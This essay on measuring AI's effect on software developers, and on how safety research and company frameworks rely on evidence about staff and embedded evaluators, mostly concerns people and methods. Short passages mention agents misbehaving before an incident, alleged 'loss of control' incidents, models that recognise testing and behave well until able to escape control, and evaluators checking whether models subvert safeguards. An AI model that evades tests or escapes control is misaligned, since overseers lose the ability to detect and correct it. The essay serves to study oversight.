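Suppose a developer has an AI agent fix a fault in a payments program, and his colleague Maya approves the fix at 5.50 p.m. without writing a comment. A trial could show whether such fixes take less time with AI. The company's logs would show when Maya approved the fix and how many lines changed. In an interview, Maya might say that she always reads payments code carefully. An observer might have seen her go through the code with the developer over lunch, or approve it while putting on her coat. The observer therefore has the best evidence of whether anyone checked the fix. But an observer might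 see only a dozen approvals that week, while the logs cover thousands.

### A trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. This order matters because people with AI may write longer code or split one job into three, which can look like extra output.

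The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models, and tasks took 19 per cent longer. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 per cent.

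The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply bad at judging time. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to compare how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. Interviews have the same problem, because people may describe what they did quite accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

Most developers recorded their screens. The researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their checks. When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. The recordings also showed that cheating was rare.

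The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose. A recording can't show whether the developer was thinking, making coffee or answering the phone, but an observer in the room could see which it was. The developers' notes and interviews helped with other questions. Developers reported, for example, that the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, which is close to what Forsythe found missing from expert systems. Becker and colleagues count this among five likely causes of the slowdown, but call their evidence about causes speculative.

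The result applies to people who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 engineers at Google, which estimated that AI made them about 21 per cent faster on a complex task, with a wide margin of error. Both trials can be right, because the people, tools and tasks were different.

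### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but does not trust these figures as a measure of how much.

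The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," one said.

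Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would reduce her total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 per cent. If she leaves those four tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

METR learned about the missing tasks by asking the developers. It might have concluded from the timings alone that AI made little difference. Some developers also told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

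METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them would refuse to take part.

### What the logs show at one company

Logs avoid this problem because they cover people doing their normal jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a business software company's records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main version.

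The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's own effect in He et al. is lower, at 1.46 times, because it compares developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. The typical pull request also got larger, which is evidence that developers were not just splitting up their work to meet the target.

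The share of pull requests the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and any later difficulty in maintaining the code.

Reviewing changed much more. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

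For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. Given these percentages, the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more of this work in total. But the number that no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Code reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. By June 2026, pull requests with detectable AI use received 36 per cent as many review comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024. Other pull requests received 46 per cent as many.

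### What an observer would add to the logs

At the company in He and colleagues' study, human reviewers approved about half of the pull requests without commenting, both before and after AI arrived. These approvals look the same in the logs whether the reviewer read every line, trusted the author or relied on the software. An observer could record whether the reviewer opened the files, what she looked at first, whether she had already discussed the change with its author, and what she did when she didn't understand something.

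Logs also don't reliably show who feels responsible. They name the account that approved a change, but the programmer who submitted it may be relying on the reviewer to find mistakes while the reviewer relies on the software. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, with no human reviewer. An observer could ask who gets called if that code fails at night, and whether that person has ever read it. If it is the programmer, who was under pressure to double his output, he may be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system he had little control over.

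Some of the gaps would be easy to fill by visiting the company. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of the pull requests had a "created-by-ai" label, but He and colleagues could not see how the company attached it. A visitor could probably find out in a morning. If developers add the label themselves, its meaning may vary between teams.

### Asking large numbers of people

Surveys are quick and can reach many workplaces. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and students. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the typical answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor result.

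METR gives several reasons to treat the reported gains with caution. Only about 2 per cent of the people it cold-emailed responded. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven respondents reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

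Replacing people's estimates with a language model's doesn't solve this problem. In another exercise, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the employee. The researcher treated these figures as a rough upper limit and thought the true gains were substantially lower.

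Interviews can also reach thousands of people. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Gamwell and Surles, 2026) describes Remesh, a platform that combines open questions with voting by up to 5,000 participants, who don't have to be online at the same time. A chatbot interviewer could also ask each person follow-up questions, so it could collect far more detail than a questionnaire about how thousands of developers say they review code. But a developer who sincerely believes she reads all the code will say so to a chatbot as readily as to a person, and the chatbot can't watch her work to check whether she does.

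An AI company that interviewed its own users this way would also have a conflict of interest. It would choose the questions and decide which results to publish. Its sample would probably miss people who had given up on the product. If it used its own model to summarise the answers, any tendency to make them sound more positive would favour the company. Publishing the questions in advance and letting outsiders read a random sample of the transcripts would help.

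The same conflict arises when a company surveys its staff. According to METR, Anthropic's reports on two of its models included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and a later report included a poll of 130. METR suspects that the respondents overstated their gains by counting time saved on tasks they would have skipped without AI. By contrast, the company in the study by He and colleagues had no part in the analysis, which makes the results more credible, but outsiders can't check the private data.

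### AI as a fieldworker's assistant

Gamwell and Surles suggest that anthropologists could study larger groups if software handled the volume of material and people interpreted it. They build such software, so they have an interest in its success. One of their programs, Ferret, gives the sources for each answer, and another, Cotheorist, suggests findings for a researcher to check. Their essay describes these tools but doesn't test them.

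*Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) describes a less encouraging experience. The three researchers study future cars, and they spent about nine months, until March 2025, trying out AI at each stage of their work. In one study they filmed drivers and passengers to learn how people draw each other's attention to things outside the car. Software transcribed the speech within minutes, with about 90 per cent accuracy. This saved a lot of typing, but the transcripts left out the gestures and glances that the study was about.

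The automatic notes were worse. In one, the software labeled the moderator's remark about a memory card as a participant's concern. The researchers spent several days correcting the transcripts and coding the video by hand. When they asked the software to find patterns, it produced plausible summaries without citing each supporting moment in the recordings, so they could check a finding only by repeating the analysis.

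St. Gray and colleagues also asked models to play customers, then tested a prototype on real people. The real people raised many of the same themes but had completely different preferences between versions. The models' summaries could also change the meaning of what was said. One turned a simulated customer's remark that an on-screen assistant might be useful *if* it reduced stress into a statement that it did reduce stress. The researchers recommend against using AI to replace participants or letting it analyse data on its own.

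Some of these faults are specific to the models of 2024, and better software can link each finding to its source. But the more the researchers used the models, the less time they spent trying to understand the material themselves, and this may be harder to avoid. Similarly, some Toronto doctors remembered less about patients after they stopped typing their own notes. Coding is slow, but it is how a fieldworker gets to know her notes. If software does it for her, she may not remember an odd remark from the second week that contradicts the conclusion she reaches in the tenth.

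### Is fieldwork too slow and too small?

A fieldworker who follows Howell's advice and stays for twenty months will see AI tools replaced several times. Anything she learns about one version's mistakes will probably be out of date before she publishes it. But the other methods can be slow too. METR's second trial began in August 2025 and had produced only unreliable figures by the following February. A study by He and colleagues used 28 months of logs and needed most of them, because developers' output doubled only after about nine months of using AI. A three-month study would have missed much of the gain.

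Fieldwork can also be quicker. Gamwell and Surles describe a consultancy that fitted ethnography into two-week periods by looking only for findings that would affect the next product decision. Two weeks may be enough to learn why reviewers ignore a warning, but not how a junior developer's judgement changes when she stops writing code.

The objection about size is stronger. One observer can't watch 802 developers, and a company that wants to know whether unreviewed code has doubled since the spring should look at its logs. But an observer can find out what the company should be counting.

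### From a mechanism to a rate

These methods can work together. In METR's second trial, developers' explanations revealed how the trial was going wrong, and a survey showed how common the problem was. A study by He et al. also built on other researchers' qualitative work, which had suggested that developers need time to learn the tools. The study's logs showed that output rose as developers used AI more, but this may be because productive developers use it more.

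A similar study could examine approvals without comments. Suppose an observer spends six weeks with one team and watches 50 of these approvals. In 20 cases the reviewer approves the change without reading it, usually because the AI reviewer has already passed it. The observer notices that these 20 approvals tend to come within a minute of the reviewer opening the page. Researchers can then use the logs to count approvals made that quickly.

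She first checks the one-minute rule against what she saw. It flags 16 of the 20 unread changes, but also 3 of the 30 that reviewers had read, because some changes are short. The company then applies the rule to 10,000 such approvals from all its teams, and it flags 2,400. If the rule's error rates are the same across all teams, about 2,000 of the 10,000 changes went unread. The rule would correctly flag 1,600 of those and wrongly flag 800 of the 8,000 that somebody had read. Without the observer's notes, the company would not know that a third of the changes it had flagged had probably been read.

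The weak point is the assumption that the rule works equally well in every team. If a team discusses every change over lunch, nearly all its quick approvals might be careful ones. The observer should therefore spend a few days with two or three other teams before anyone relies on the total.

A trial could then test a remedy by hiding the AI reviewer's verdict, for a random half of the changes, until the human reviewer had given hers. With the reviewers' agreement, the company would plant harmless faults in some changes, compare how many the reviewers caught in each half, and remove the faults before release. If hiding the verdict made no difference, the observer could go back to find out why. She might find that the reviewers had been opening each page and waiting a minute before approving it, because they had heard about the rule.

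## How AI safety research and company safety frameworks treat this evidence

### What safety papers measure

AI safety researchers mostly publish measurements of AI systems, while fieldworkers and historians study the people around those systems. To estimate the imbalance, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics. The table shows some of the methods and evidence it recorded, and a paper could have more than one.

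| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The number of AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over those six years, about 24 safety papers studied people, about 17 drew on a system in use, and about 9 audited one.

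These figures describe what researchers put in their abstracts. A team that watched nurses use a model but mentioned only its accuracy in the abstract would count as using automated metrics alone. Silva and Oduro had a second language model re-code samples of the papers, and it mostly agreed about which papers belonged to safety or ethics and which mentioned harm to people. But they did not report checking the labels for methods and evidence, which the table is based on. Even if the first model had missed three out of every four studies of people, the true share would still be under 5 per cent.

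The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro count research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety, and research on harm to people and groups as ethics, so they are more likely to classify a study of people as ethics. They chose this narrow definition because companies' safety frameworks use it. Others define safety more broadly. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights treated discrimination as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro's count also covers only ten conferences, none of them on human-computer interaction, and leaves out journals and company reports.

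Silva and Oduro openly argue that AI cannot be safe while racism against Black people goes unaddressed, and they link the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. They also said which results would have contradicted them, which is a good safeguard, and their figures on methods don't depend on their argument about race. But the figures can't show why researchers leave people out. Safety papers at these conferences rarely study people, but they also rarely study catastrophe directly, which should interest even safety researchers who reject Silva and Oduro's argument entirely. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

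### Why so few safety researchers study people

One reason safety researchers seldom use anthropological and historical evidence may be that they seldom work with people who do. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

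They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

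In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed 95 per cent of 3,555 papers as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. But a paper can get their lowest engagement score just by never mentioning the other field. They leave it to anthropologists and sociologists to study what keeps the institutions apart.

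For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline, researchers valued studies of people more than their current practice reflected, and they were more enthusiastic about field studies than laboratory ones.

Researchers in different disciplines disagreed about how informative such studies are. For a serious problem that already exists, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller, and everyone's preference was 0.33 points smaller for problems still in the future. If these effects add up, technical researchers saw an advantage of only 0.09 points in studying people to learn about a future catastrophe.

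Researchers named lack of time as their main obstacle, followed by money and access to participants. One interviewee thought a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study of people after losing a grant. Students also depend on their supervisors. One student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in the things that I think are important."

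Many interviewees doubted the measurements that safety research relies on. They worried about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. An industry researcher complained that people make up a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as "the metric for goodness". The falls software in the invented hospital had a subtler version of this problem. Its score measured how well the software predicted falls, but the hospital took the score as a measure of how many falls the software would prevent.

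Research with people can have the same fault. One interviewee called existing trials of how people use AI poorly designed, and another questioned how researchers measure trust. Bo and colleagues therefore warn against "human-washing", or adding participants to make a study look valid. For example, paying 20 students to mark a chatbot's medical answers as helpful or unhelpful would show very little about how the chatbot would work on a hospital ward.

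Bo and colleagues found most participants through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and about 71 per cent worked in universities. People who see no value in studying people were probably less likely to attend or to answer the survey. The results therefore likely overstate enthusiasm, and the differences between disciplines may be larger than they appear.

### The people a safety framework relies on

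Safety frameworks turn test results into decisions. Silva and Oduro report that most developers' frameworks cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Among the exceptions, NVIDIA's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use.

OpenAI's report on an August update to GPT-5.6 shows how a threshold works. OpenAI ran its capability tests with the two models at their highest reasoning setting, to get an upper limit on what they could do. Neither reached OpenAI's "High" level in AI self-improvement, so the company applied the same safeguards it had already described for GPT-5.6.

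Testing is a sensible way to answer a question about models. But the safeguards also depend on people, and testing a model can't show what its developer's staff will do.

Staff have to report warnings, and the warnings have to reach someone who can act on them. Before the Hugging Face incident, people at OpenAI had noticed agents misbehaving in May and looked into an alert in June, but the test continued. OpenAI has since dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. The claim about colleagues is second-hand and comes from someone who had just lost his job, but even an unjustified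 fear could keep people quiet. Comparing the number of internal warnings before and after the dismissals would help show whether staff became less willing to report problems.

Staff also have to follow procedures, and Uber's staff neglected theirs. At NASA, people followed the rules and still came to accept O-ring damage, through a process called the normalization of deviance. A company can likewise comply with its safety framework and miss the danger. When a procedure requires a person to check an AI's output, the record from Allegheny County suggests that the person will catch some errors but miss many.

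Finally, managers have to accept delay when a model crosses a threshold. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A historian could test these allegations by finding times when safety work clashed with a launch date and checking whether the company changed the date or the safety work.

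A framework's text is poor evidence on any of these points. Forsythe distinguished what people value, what they say they do, and what an observer sees them do. *AI governance needs anthropologists*, an essay lestarjette wrote with an AI model's help, argues that companies' governance documents rest almost entirely on values and self-description. The essay doesn't survey such documents, but a framework is by nature a statement of what a company intends.

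### Testing a claim about staff

Some technical safety organisations now make a similar argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, a company's rules, safeguards and working habits matter as much as its model. It gives the example of how a company responds to worrying behaviour.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo focuses mainly on models that secretly work against their developers, but the approach would work equally well for claims about people, and it gives field evidence a role in a safety case.

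Suppose a company states in its safety case that someone with the power to stop a training run reviews every serious alert within an hour. The log shows that staff acknowledged all of last month's alerts in time. An observer then spends three weeks with the on-call team and sees 40 alerts. Staff handle 34 of them as the safety case describes. The other six arrive at night. Each time, the engineer on duty acknowledges the alert from bed but leaves it until morning, because only a director can stop the run and nobody wants to wake her.

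Those six alerts refute the claim as written, and they are a reason to consider letting the night engineer stop the run. Confirming the claim by watching would be much harder. Even if 7 per cent of all alerts went wrong, the observer would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing 40 in a row go right, and staff may be more careful while she is there. A few weeks of fieldwork can therefore do more to challenge a safety case than to support one.

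Incident reports could use the same kind of evidence. METR's proposed incident investigations would include interviewing employees and studying training conditions as well as reading transcripts, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The ethnographic audit trail Wu proposed could show who saw each warning and whom they told, if a company agreed to keep one.

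### What came of the September pledge

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within days, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to examine incidents and companies' oversight practices as well as models. They also wanted evaluators to control what they publish and have no other significant business with the companies.

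Control over publication was soon in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. One proposal under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would probably make other employees more guarded.

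The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

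A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
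| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |

These are valuable subjects, but all four assignments focus on models and the tests and monitors around them. None is mainly about how staff respond to a warning.

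The evaluators also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

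In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. He is right about the current terms, though OpenAI could still widen the evaluators' access after the pilot.

He also quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A similar rule would matter a great deal to an ethnographer. Under it, the researchers in Thailand could have counted the rejected images themselves, but they would have needed permission to report what nurses told them about their frustration. The rule guards against relying on one employee, who can easily be mistaken. Ethnographers guard against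 such mistakes by asking several people and watching what they do, which is difficult if the company decides whom they can meet.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

A safety researcher could object that fieldwork misses the risks that matter most. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that safety researchers try to get ahead of harms that "haven't concretely materialized yet". Fieldworkers can't observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and no historian could study it afterward if AI killed everyone.

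Researchers can study how a company responds to danger long before any catastrophe. Sagan, for example, learned a good deal about nuclear safety from near-accidents. AI companies already deal with alerts and argue about whether to stop a test, and people would have to handle both well in a worse emergency.

This reply doesn't cover a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control. A fieldworker would see staff following every procedure correctly until it was too late. Technical researchers would have to find such a model, which is difficult because a model may recognise that it is being tested. A fieldworker could still find out whether anyone would act on a bad test result.

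Another objection is that fieldwork doesn't itself produce the thresholds a framework needs for deciding when to add safeguards, though its findings can lead to one. For example, if an observer finds that the night engineer doesn't like to wake the director, the company could send harmless practice alerts at random times and require that 95 per cent of them reach someone who can stop a run within an hour. Somebody would have to choose that percentage, just as somebody had to decide where "High" begins. The staff might also learn to spot the practice alerts, so an observer would need to return from time to time.

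Not every finding can be quantified, or needs to be. An engineer's account of why she kept quiet about a fault can be enough to show that a reporting system isn't working.

The objection that access compromises the observer, which Suchman raised about anthropologists inside companies, is harder to answer. AI companies choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. Publishing the terms of access helps, and so does using several evaluators with different funders. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

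None of this gives an evaluator a court's power to demand documents. If California's case leads to the disclosure of internal messages, historians could compare them with what the evaluators reported from inside the company.
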